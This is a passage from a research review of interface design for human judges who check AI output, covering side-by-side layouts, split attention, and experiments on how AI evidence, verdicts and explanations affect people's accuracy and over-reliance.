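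Elsewhere in the same experiment, size did matter. With the two maps combined, pilots were faster and 12% more accurate on a large display than on a small one. In the deer experiments, by contrast, students did no worse when a single page filled a quarter of the monitor than when it filled the whole screen. But those pages were simple charts and tables. Readers are more likely to do worse when a column of small print is shrunk, and the designer can check this by having people read it at its final size.

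Jang and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Staggers in which nurses found target items faster on densely packed screens than on a series of emptier ones, with no difference in average accuracy. Searching one crowded screen was apparently quicker than paging through several. Material people don't need slows them down, but a dense screen may contain very little of it.

Side-by-side panels can also need adjusting as a judge reads. Jang and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Bly and Rosenberg in which tiled windows, which never cover each other, suited tasks where people seldom had to adjust them, while overlapping windows suited tasks with a lot of adjusting. Two narrow columns that each need constant scrolling might therefore save a judge less work than the designer expects, because matching passages rarely line up.

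Asking people which layout they like is not enough to show which one works better. Jang and Schunn mention two studies in which people initially chose a single window or monitor over having an extra one, even though the extra one helped with the work.

### Text next to pictures

Research on learning materials offers more evidence about written explanations. Split attention is the work of going back and forth between two sources that make sense only together, such as a diagram and its explanatory text. An integrated design puts each piece of text beside the part of the diagram it explains. A separated design puts the text elsewhere, usually on the same page.

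*Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018) combined 58 comparisons involving 2,426 learners. On average, learners scored 0.63 standard deviations higher with integrated designs than with separated ones, a sizeable effect for a change that takes little effort. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 74% of the people who studied an integrated design would score higher than the average person who studied a separated one.

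Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2019), a German summary of the analysis for teachers, reports an advantage of 0.74 when the text and picture contained different information, but a statistically unreliable 0.26 when people could understand the picture on its own. The advantage was also smaller on computers (0.50) than on printed worksheets (0.80). A claim and its rebuttal normally contain different information, so they resemble the cases with the larger benefit.

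The summary also describes an experiment in which 48 pupils learned about angles. Some had a diagram with the labels in place, some had the labels listed separately, and some dragged the labels into place themselves. The pupils who moved the labels did about as well as those with the finished diagram, and both groups did clearly better than the pupils with the separate list. A judge might benefit similarly from being able to pin a quotation next to the claim it contradicts, especially if the designer can't predict which passages will matter.

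More recent experiments make the overall figure look less reliable. In *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, Zhang, de Koning and Paas (2024) gave 146 university students a computer lesson about the kidney, with the text and picture either integrated or separated and shown at a large or small size. Neither layout nor size had a detectable effect on what the students remembered or understood, or on how much unnecessary effort they reported. Zhang and colleagues list several other recent failures to find the split-attention effect.

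The usual explanation, that separated text overloads working memory, is also in doubt. *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2020) reviewed the evidence for this explanation. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the studies that measured mental load did not find that separated materials increased it.

*The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* varied the distance between sources. People took longer to combine a picture with text when the two were further apart. With realistic learning materials, they made fewer eye movements between text and picture when these were separate, but learned just as much. Much as in the deer experiments, distance changed how people worked but not the result.

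These studies are only indirect evidence about judging. Learners took tests on what they had understood or could apply, whereas a judge can usually go back to the material before deciding. Almost all the comparisons also paired text with a picture. Two passages of argument may be harder to match up than text and a picture, because a picture shows where each label belongs.

### How many items justify a second window

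Plumlee and Ware (2006), in *Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces*, offer a way of estimating when it is worth showing two things at once. They divide the time for a task into setup and visits. In its simplest form, the model is

T = S + V × (B + D)

where T is the total time, S is the setup time, V is the number of visits, B is the time it takes to get to an item, and D is the time spent looking at it. Opening another window adds to S but reduces B, because the eyes can then move between items without the mouse.

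The experiment that tested the model used groups of coloured shapes scattered across a large map. People had to find the one group out of six that matched a sample group. The other five each differed from the sample in a single shape. The groups were so far apart that people could not make out the shapes in two of them at once on the main map. To compare groups, people zoomed out and back in with one interface, and with the other they opened two small windows and kept one over the sample.

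The number of shapes matters because people can reliably hold only about three simple objects in visual memory. With three shapes in each group, one look at the sample may be enough. With seven, people have to go back and forth. Plumlee and Ware estimated the time for each interface before running the experiment, where n is the number of shapes in a group:

- zooming: 15.5 + 4.5n seconds
- windows: 29.0 + 0.7n seconds

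For two shapes, the formulas give 24.5 seconds with zooming and about 30 with windows, so zooming is faster. For seven, they give 47 seconds with zooming and about 34 with windows. The two methods take equal time at about three and a half shapes. In the experiment, which involved 20 people, windows also became faster between three and four shapes.

The model did not predict the errors. People using the zoom were much more likely to pick a group that didn't match, especially when the groups were large. When each group had seven shapes, they visited the group they eventually chose 1.7 times on average. Someone who remembered three shapes at a time would need two visits to check them all, and someone who remembered one at a time would need four. Many people evidently stopped before checking every shape.

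Plumlee and Ware then tracked the eyes of ten people using the windows. They looked back and forth even more often than someone remembering one shape at a time would need to, and they made fewer errors than the people who had zoomed. So people checked less when each visit took more effort, as it did with zooming.

Shapes are harder to put into words than most evidence, which limits how far this applies to text. People in the first experiment probably named the shapes to remember them between visits when they were zooming, because silently repeating a list of animals slowed them then but made no significant difference when they had windows. A judge can easily remember "fell by 25%" while switching tabs, but a hurried judge is likely to drop the qualifications from a sentence that has three of them.

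Plumlee and Ware advise considering extra views when a comparison involves more than two or three features and switching takes more than a second or two. In their experiment, much of the extra time windows required went to opening and resizing them. If a judge's screen already has its columns in place, almost none of that time is needed, and a side-by-side layout should help with even fewer items.

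### When lost time becomes lost accuracy

Plumlee and Ware suggest that looking back at something takes roughly one second if viewers only move their eyes and five if they have to zoom. Suppose a judge has ten minutes to check 12 claims, each against one piece of evidence, and looks back three times per claim. Those 36 looks would take 36 seconds with eye movements alone and 180 seconds with zooming. The difference is 144 seconds, or 24% of the time limit.

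Whether the judge has time for this depends on how long the reading and thinking take. After the look-backs, a judge whose look-backs are quick has 564 seconds left, or 47 per pair, and a judge whose look-backs are slow has 420, or 35 per pair. Judges who need between 35 and 47 seconds of reading and thinking per pair will therefore finish only with the layout that makes look-backs quick. Faster judges will finish with either layout, and slower judges with neither.

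A judge who needs 40 seconds per pair, not counting look-backs, would finish all 12 pairs in 516 seconds if each of the 36 look-backs took one second. If each took five seconds, the judge would need 660 seconds, a minute over the 10-minute limit. The judge could then keep checking as thoroughly and complete only ten pairs, or finish all 12 by cutting the look-backs to 24.

If the judge runs out of time, and one decisive flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 12 pairs, the flaw has a 1 in 6 chance of being in a pair the judge has not finished checking. A judge who would otherwise always catch the flaw, and who guesses between two answers after missing it, would be right about 92% of the time instead of 100%. The effect of cutting the look-backs is harder to estimate, and it may be worse, because the judge reaches the end and could believe that every pair was properly checked.

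The five-second figure comes from zooming around a map, and switching tabs may well be quicker. In the monitor experiment by Jang and colleagues, the reported totals imply that changing pages took between one and three seconds, not counting the time spent finding the right place on the page. At two seconds per look-back, the total would be 72 seconds, only 36 more than with the items side by side, or 6% of the limit. Short pages that reopen where the judge left them should come close to two seconds per look-back. Long pages that jump back to the top may take more than five.

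The calculation also assumes that the judge looks back equally often with either layout, which people usually don't do. In the monitor experiment, they compensated by taking notes and studying each page for longer, and stayed as accurate. People in the map experiment stopped early instead and became less accurate. The tasks probably explain the difference. The students in the deer task had a fixed sum to complete, paper to write on and no time limit, whereas the people matching shapes could stop whenever a match seemed likely enough. Plumlee and Ware add that boredom and weak incentives encourage guessing, and that more motivated people would probably make fewer errors.

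Judging a debate is more like matching shapes in this respect. The judge doesn't have to compare every claim with every reply, and feels able to reach a verdict long before finishing the comparison. A notes panel that stays in view could make the task more like the deer experiments, though it would take up some of the screen.

This also makes it risky to treat infrequent look-backs as a sign that a tabbed design works. Judges who open the tab with the opposing evidence once and never return may have understood it the first time, or they may have found it too much trouble to go back. A designer can tell which only by checking the judges' accuracy on cases with known answers.

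## Choosing which parts of the AI's output to show

An AI system that checks a claim can supply the web pages it found, quotations from them, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. Leaving some of these out makes the rest easier to fit on one screen, and it can also change how often judges accept the AI's mistakes.

### The parts of an AI fact-check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ten versions of a fact-checking screen. Their assistant, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked one sentence at a time from Gemini's answers to users. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for evidence on each claim, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The table shows the parts of its output for a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C.

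| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The AI's queries, with a snippet from each page it found | Results for "recommended daily value of vitamin c" |
| Evidence | A numbered list of the most relevant quotations | "Amount per 100g: 58.8 mg" |
| Reasoning | Each factual claim in the sentence, with a summary of the evidence on it | Adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg, so strawberries are a good source |
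| Verdict | A rating for each claim and for the whole sentence | Accurate |
| Confidence | How sure the AI is of its verdict | High (95%) |

A judge who is shown only the search results must find the two figures and compare them. A judge who is shown the evidence has the figures but still has to compare them. The AI's reasoning already includes the comparison, which saves the judge work if the reasoning is sound but can mislead them if it is not.

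To calculate the confidence score, Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded any outputs in the wrong format. The score was the share of the remaining outputs with the most common verdict. If 40 outputs remained and 24 had the verdict "accurate", the overall verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 60%.

### Evidence without a verdict

On all 1,918 sentences in the test set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues compared the screens on these 280 sentences because a human judge has the most to add there.

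Each person saw only one of the ten versions, and about 72 people saw each. One version gave no help, eight showed different parts of the assistant's output, and the last showed two complete write-ups supporting opposite verdicts. Everyone could also search the web.

| What the screen showed | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% |
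| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% |

Only the combination of search results and evidence reliably beat working alone (p = 0.023), with a gain of six points over an unaided score of 67.3%. A figure caption gives the unaided score as 69.3%, which would make the gain four points, but 67.3% fits the paper's separate scores for right and wrong AI verdicts.

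Showing people the assistant's evidence without its verdict helped when the verdict was right. They scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did no visible harm. People who saw it scored 64.0% and people working alone scored 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. As Jain and colleagues point out, the quotations may have been sound even where the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

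Adding reasoning and verdicts caused over-reliance. When the assistant was wrong, people shown both had about 54% lower odds of judging correctly than people working alone. A drop in odds of that size would lower an accuracy of 61.5% to roughly 43%. Adding a confidence score as well was similarly harmful, while a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning was less harmful. People shown only a verdict, or reasoning without verdicts, also did worse than unaided people when the assistant was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. The versions that did the most harm when the assistant was wrong also helped the most when it was right, so the harm did not show in their average scores.

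The ranking of the versions is less certain than it looks in the table. People who saw the evidence did reliably better than those who saw a verdict with a confidence score or two opposing write-ups, but not reliably better than those who saw search results alone or the fuller outputs. Because the experiment compared nine versions with unaided work, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.006 for significance.

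An older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found much the same pattern. Each of 80 people judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each person had one of five kinds of help. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave a verdict and explained it. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

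| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

People's average accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with an explanation (74%). They were faster with an explanation, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Most of those who resisted a wrong explanation noticed that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it.

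People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With every kind of help, their average confidence in their wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who read passages were more confident than people who read explanations, whether they were right or wrong.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and a task closer to checking an AI's work. Its 162 participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. Some answers were simple, such as the location of a study, and others were lists or summaries. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A button beside each answer opened a side panel with the full article, three passages from it, or another AI's explanation.

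The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for how often people accepted an answer, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What the side panel showed | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 81% |
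| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly among the three, and people were equally confident with each. But people with the explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as people with the passages. Irons and colleagues also tested accuracy on wrong answers directly and found it significantly lower with the explanation.

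Part of this gap comes from how the researchers produced the explanations. They asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes objected anyway, but a system that was actually checking for errors would probably have misled people less often. The experiment is closer to consultancy, where an adviser may have to defend a wrong answer, than to an ordinary fact-check.

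Passages can leave out something the judge needs. On simple answers, people were about equally accurate with all three kinds of help. On lists and summaries, they did best with the full article, although its advantage over the passages could have been due to chance. They also accepted fewer of these answers with the passages than with the article, perhaps because they rejected what they could not confirm. Designers who show selected passages should therefore also let the judge open the whole source.

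### When an explanation is worth its risks

Whether an explanation raises average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be the share of claims on which it is right. Using the results of Si and colleagues, the expected accuracy is

- with an explanation: 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)
- with passages: 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

People would score about the same with explanations as with passages if the AI were right about 70% of the time. If it were right 60% of the time, they would score about 66% with explanations and 69% with passages. If it were right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% and 78%. The break-even point is rough, since only 16 people saw each version, and people might rely more on an AI after seeing it be right more often. But it fits the experiments at Google DeepMind. There, evidence alone did best on sentences that the assistant got right only 60.5% of the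 time, and some fuller versions did better on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 claims and gets 950 right. By the same figures, people with explanations would misjudge about 33 of the 50 claims the AI got wrong, and people with passages would misjudge 23. On the other 950 claims, people with explanations would make about 124 mistakes and people with passages about 200. If a missed AI error does much more harm than a false alarm, passages could still be the better choice.

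A designer can avoid some of this trade-off by sending only some cases to people. When Jain and colleagues let the assistant decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the other 280 to unaided people, accuracy over the whole set was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. Accuracy was 91.3% when people had search results and evidence for the 280. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. This approach also requires a confidence score that falls when the AI is likely to be wrong.

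### Showing a case for each side

One possible remedy when people trust a single explanation too much is to show them another that argues the opposite. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write one paragraph supporting each claim and one refuting it, and showed the two side by side. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Since ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, overall accuracy was about 69%, no better than with passages.

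One example shows why people struggled. The claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting paragraph gave the same rank, while the refuting one gave fifth, which was correct. Both cited Wikipedia. Putting the paragraphs side by side showed the reader where they disagreed, but the reader had no source on the screen to settle it.

People most often said they chose the side with the stronger argument (42% of their reasons). In another 27% of cases, they noticed that both paragraphs supported the same answer, even though ChatGPT was supposed to argue for opposite answers. A more capable debater would be less likely to make this mistake.

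The two opposing write-ups in the Google DeepMind experiment did include quotations and search results. People who saw them also avoided over-relying on the assistant, but they became less willing to use it when it was right. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suggest two reasons: they had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides, and people may have stopped reading because this version had twice as much text as the next longest. In both experiments, neither side could answer the other, so the results provide little evidence about debates with rebuttals.

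### Practice and pay

Search results and evidence no longer made a reliable difference when Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Without help, they scored 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Seeing the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their score to 70.0%.

This also casts doubt on the 91.3% figure for the combined system, which came from a repeat of the evidence version that was open to people who had taken part before. Participants in that repeat individually scored 75.1% on the difficult sentences, only a point more than practised people later scored without help. In the later round, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who had the evidence.

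Offering a bonus for accuracy had a smaller effect. Separate groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not reliably raise overall accuracy, with or without help. People offered it scored 68.9% alone and 72.4% with the evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus also did not stop people from being misled by wrong verdicts backed by reasoning.

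A screen that helps newcomers may slow down or mislead the same people a few months later. In the main experiment, people took longer with every kind of help than they did alone, and they took longest with only search results. Once practised judges gain no accuracy from the help, that extra time may be wasted. The AI will change too. The sentences in these experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, and a current assistant would probably be unsure about different ones.

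### Where content and layout changed together

When these experiments changed the content shown, the layout changed too. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the assistant's output appeared in a blue box above the sentence and the rating scale. The full output began with the reasoning and a verdict on each claim, followed by the overall verdict and confidence score. Next came the quotations, which were already expanded, and then the search results, which people had to expand one query at a time.

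Someone reading the full output from the top therefore saw the AI's conclusion before any quotation. Removing the reasoning and verdicts shortened the box and moved the quotations nearer the top. The better result could come from the missing verdict, the shorter text, the new position of the quotations, or some mixture. The weak result for showing search results alone is also hard to interpret. If the search results stayed folded in that version, people had to click repeatedly to find what the evidence version showed at once.

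For the debate version, Jain and colleagues do not report whether the two write-ups were side by side or one above the other. If they were stacked, a person would have had to scroll past one complete write-up to reach the other. The low score is therefore weak evidence against showing people two opposing cases, and no evidence about whether the cases should be side by side.

The comparison by Si and colleagues has a similar problem. The explanations were short and fully visible, whereas the ten passages averaged 188 words each and only the most relevant was open, so people had to click to read the other nine. People took a minute and a half longer with the passages, and they may have spent some of that time opening them and deciding which to read.

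People may still read evidence that they have to click to open. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got wrong. Each claim came with two pieces of evidence, each in a box that people could click open on the same screen. Almost two-thirds of people opened both boxes for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that the paper cites, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside pages. Keeping the evidence on the same screen probably made it easier to get to, although the tasks in those studies also differed.

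People read less of the evidence when they also had an explanation. Of those who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who also saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

Warren and colleagues found no clear increase in over-reliance when people saw explanations. People accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the AI's certainty. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that people's comments suggest they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

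Everyone in the experiment could open the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved their decisions. There are also reasons to expect less over-reliance than Si and colleagues found. The explanations quoted the numbered evidence, which made them easier to check, and there were two documents to read instead of ten. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and "do more research", a safe option for anyone with doubts, so they did not have to decide whether a claim was true.

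In pilot sessions, the task seemed to affect how much attention people paid to the AI. When Warren and colleagues first asked people to judge the claims with no time limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. Judges under time pressure may depend on an explanation they would otherwise ignore.

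If a designer does show a verdict, its position may matter. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people saw GPT-4's answers to difficult questions about subjects such as law and surgery, then researched the answers online. They became more confident in the answers after this research, even when the answers were wrong. Evidence that a judge reads after a verdict may therefore do less to correct it than the designer hopes.

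One alternative is to hide the AI's verdict until the judge has read the evidence and recorded an answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. But according to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), such measures have reduced over-reliance without making people better at telling when to trust the AI. A judge who has already committed to an answer might keep it even when the AI is right.

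## Attaching evidence and criticism to each claim

A judge who has the right material on the screen still has to work out which evidence bears on which claim. Software can do some of this matching by splitting an answer into single claims, putting quotations beside them, marking related items with colours or lines, and attaching criticism to the words it concerns. In experiments, such tools have helped people find relevant material and notice flaws. There is less evidence that they help people decide whether a claim is true.

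### Splitting an answer into single claims

In the hospital example, the sentence "the programme cut hospital admissions" claims both that admissions fell and that the programme caused the fall. The quotation about 120 and 90 supports only the first claim, so a judge who treats the sentence as a single claim may accept all of it because part of it is supported.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Summary Verification Space, a system for checking AI-written summaries of many documents. The system uses a language model to divide each summary sentence into claims that a person could check separately. It then searches the documents for sentences about each claim, and a model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence.

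In one example, the system checked a sentence stating that Hurricane Harvey intensified over unusually warm water and then reached Texas "as a Category 5 storm with 130 mph winds". It split the sentence in two and found support for the claim about warm water, but labelled the claim about landfall as contradicted because a source described Harvey as a Category 4 storm. The landfall claim could have been split again into category and wind speed, since 130 mph is within the Category 4 range. A judge who read only the label might reject the wind speed along with the category.

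The system also colours the background of each sentence in proportion to the labels on its claims. This gives every claim equal weight, so a sentence with three trivial true claims and one decisive false claim would be three-quarters green.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes software that answers questions about scientific papers. It extracts the claims in each paper beforehand, compares them with the claims in the AI's answer, and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. With the hospital report, that list might include the comparison group's figures even if no opponent had mentioned them.

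A list of omissions can itself have gaps, so a judge should not assume from an empty list that the answer covers everything important. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their method on biomedical abstracts, it recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. It recovered 62% of the claims in a second set, which another AI model had written from research papers, although errors in that set may explain some of the difference.

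### Quotations, colours and lines

The simplest way to attach evidence to a claim is to put a quotation next to it. Xu and colleagues instead highlight the relevant sentences inside each source document and collapse the rest into small placeholders, so the judge can see what surrounds a quotation without opening the whole document.

Software may miss evidence that doesn't resemble the claim. The system keeps a source sentence if it is similar enough in meaning to the claim, as measured by a language model, or if it contains enough of the claim's words. The sentence "the comparison group fell from 118 to 89" shares only the word "the" with the claim "the programme cut hospital admissions", so whether the system found it would depend almost entirely on the measure of meaning. If the system missed it, the judge would see support for the fall in admissions and nothing against the programme's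 role.

Colour can show either which items match or the AI's verdict on them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use it for matching. In their displays of maths solutions, each quantity keeps its own colour across the problem, a short summary and the solution. Xu and colleagues use green for supporting evidence and red for contradicting evidence, so the judge sees the AI's verdict as well as where to look. Since people often follow an AI's wrong verdicts, a designer may prefer to colour matching items and leave the verdict out.

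*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes another form of matching, in which highlights pair words in a claim with words in the evidence. In one example, the name "Rodney" appears in both, and a paired highlight shows the connection, which highlighting each word separately would not do. But these highlights are meant to explain what influenced a model's prediction, and a pair of words can influence a model without being good evidence for the claim.

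Lines can connect items that don't fit next to each other, such as a quotation that bears on two claims in different parts of the screen. Xu and colleagues draw lines between documents and summary sentences, coloured by whether the document supports the sentence. The lines could easily become clutter, since 60 documents and a five-sentence summary could produce as many as 300.

### Moving the documents but keeping the links

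Xu and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of documents matters when the claims, highlights, colours and lines stay the same. Eighteen people each used three layouts on a 27-inch monitor. With each layout they did ten tasks on a different collection of 60 news documents, half on one broad subject and half on another. The order of the layouts varied from person to person.

The first layout was a list in a fixed order. The second, a topic map, placed documents with similar content close together and showed a dot for each summary sentence near the documents that contributed most to that sentence. The third, a summary map, placed documents more relevant to the summary further left and those related to its earlier sentences higher up.

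The software sets each document's height on the summary map to the average position of the sentences it relates to, giving more weight to stronger relationships. A document related only to sentence 2 and a document related equally to sentences 1 and 3 both have an average of 2, so they would appear near each other even though the second has nothing to do with sentence 2. The map helps a judge decide where to look, but the judge can't rely on position alone.

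| Average result | List | Topic map | Summary map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of ten | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Minutes taken | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.11 | 2.83 | 2.17 |

Compared with the list, both maps reliably improved accuracy and confidence and made the work feel easier, but only the summary map reliably saved time. These gains are large for a change in arrangement, though they came mostly from a few of the tasks. The next table shows the change in the percentage of people who answered correctly, compared with the list.

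| Task | Topic map | Summary map |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the topics in the documents | +78 points | +72 points |
| Estimate how many documents discuss a topic | +61 | +56 |
| Decide whether the summary emphasises one topic more | +28 | No reliable change |
| Find the document most relevant to the summary | No reliable change | +33 |
| Find the document least relevant to the summary | No reliable change | +28 |
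| Match documents with summary sentences (two tasks) | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Find all the documents behind a sentence's label | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Find the claim that the documents contradict | +17 | No reliable change |
| Find the claim that has no evidence either way | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The first two tasks account for more than half of the overall gain with either map. The topic map's gains of 28 and 17 points are less certain, because the three layouts did not differ significantly on those tasks in the overall tests.

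### Finding evidence and judging it

The maps mostly helped people survey the collection and find relevant documents. They made little difference to the last three tasks in the table, which concerned whether the documents supported the summary. A judge assessing the hospital programme must do both kinds of task, first finding the comparison group's figures and then working out that they undermine the claim about the programme's effect. A better arrangement could make the figures easier to find without making it easier to see what they imply.

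Debaters do much of the searching for the judge when they choose quotations, so a judge with four short quotations would probably gain little from a map of them. The map could be more useful for checking what both debaters left out. Xu and colleagues give the example of a summary of 30 business and 30 science articles. On the topic map, the dots for the summary's sentences were all near the business articles, and none were near a group of 26 documents about dark matter and experimental jet engines. A judge reading quotations one by one could easily miss an omission that large.

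The AI's labels may partly explain why the layout had so little effect on the last three tasks. In every layout, people could see which claims the AI had labelled contradicted or unsupported, and one task asked which documents had contributed to a label. People could do well by reading the labels correctly, wherever the documents were. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges who must decide from the documents without labels. With only 18 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

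The summary map raised people's confidence on some tasks without reliably improving their accuracy. Compared with the list, confidence was half a point higher when people looked for the documents behind a sentence's label, and about one point higher when they compared how much the summary emphasised two topics. A tidy map may make people feel that they have checked evidence they have only located.

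### Finer links, lower trust and the same edits

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether more detailed links would make experts more careful. They had 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edit AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. The two tasks were to improve a comparison of the papers and to improve a defence of one paper against likely criticism. Each person did one task with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary citation display.

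Both displays had three panels: the draft on the left, a chat with the AI in the middle and the sources on the right. In the citation display, clicking a sentence in an AI answer brought up the original passage, while in PaperTrail, clicking a claim in an answer highlighted the matching claim from a paper. PaperTrail also showed which relevant claims the answer had omitted and what share it had included. The experiment therefore compared finer and coarser matching in much the same layout.

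| Average result | Citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the drops in trust and ease of use were statistically significant. People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its draft. With the citation display, people who said they trusted the AI more tended to change less of the text, but this relationship almost disappeared with PaperTrail.

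The similarity score is based on how many words people changed, leaving out common words such as "the". It doesn't measure whether the changes corrected errors. Rewriting accurate sentences could lower the score, while fixing the one wrong number in a draft would barely affect it. The results therefore don't show whether PaperTrail made the final texts more or less accurate.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked participants to aim for 20 minutes per task, and the software took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one reported relying on the AI more because of it. Another found the display cluttered on a small laptop, where all three panels were in view but some windows showed only a line or two of text at once, too little to read comfortably.

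### Four formats for AI reasoning

Zhou and colleagues measured how accurately 125 undergraduates judged an AI's solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the faulty step.

The plain format showed the problem, the solution and the final answer as ordinary text. The other three put the problem and a short summary of its quantities in the left panel and the solution in the right, with matching colours across both. All three also had buttons for moving through the solution. One revealed the text one step at a time. Another presented the steps as simplified computer code, with all the lines visible. The third was a graph that connected each quantity to the results calculated from it, also revealed step by step.

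| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps, two panels | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code, two panels | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph, two panels | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were reliably better at judging solutions and finding the faulty step with each two-panel format than with plain text. The differences in accuracy among the two-panel formats could be due to chance, as could the differences in time between any two formats. The paper reports the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, probably because of a copying mistake, so the comparisons between pairs of formats are a safer guide.

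Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, which makes the accuracy scores hard to interpret. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average with any format, so a format could have raised scores just by making people more suspicious. The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a random guess would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little information about how often each format led people to reject sound reasoning.

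It also can't show how much the two panels contributed. Keeping the problem in view may have saved people from scrolling back to it, which would fit some of the research on split attention. But the same formats also added a summary, buttons and matching colours. Revealing one step at a time was probably not essential, since people did about as well with the code format, which didn't do this. To isolate the effect of layout, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the plain text in two panels with none of the other features.

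In a questionnaire afterwards, 74% to 85% of the people using each two-panel format rated the panels neutrally or positively. Because these figures combine neutral and positive ratings, they don't show how many people liked the panels, and even a positive rating wouldn't show that the panels improved accuracy.

### Critiques in a separate list

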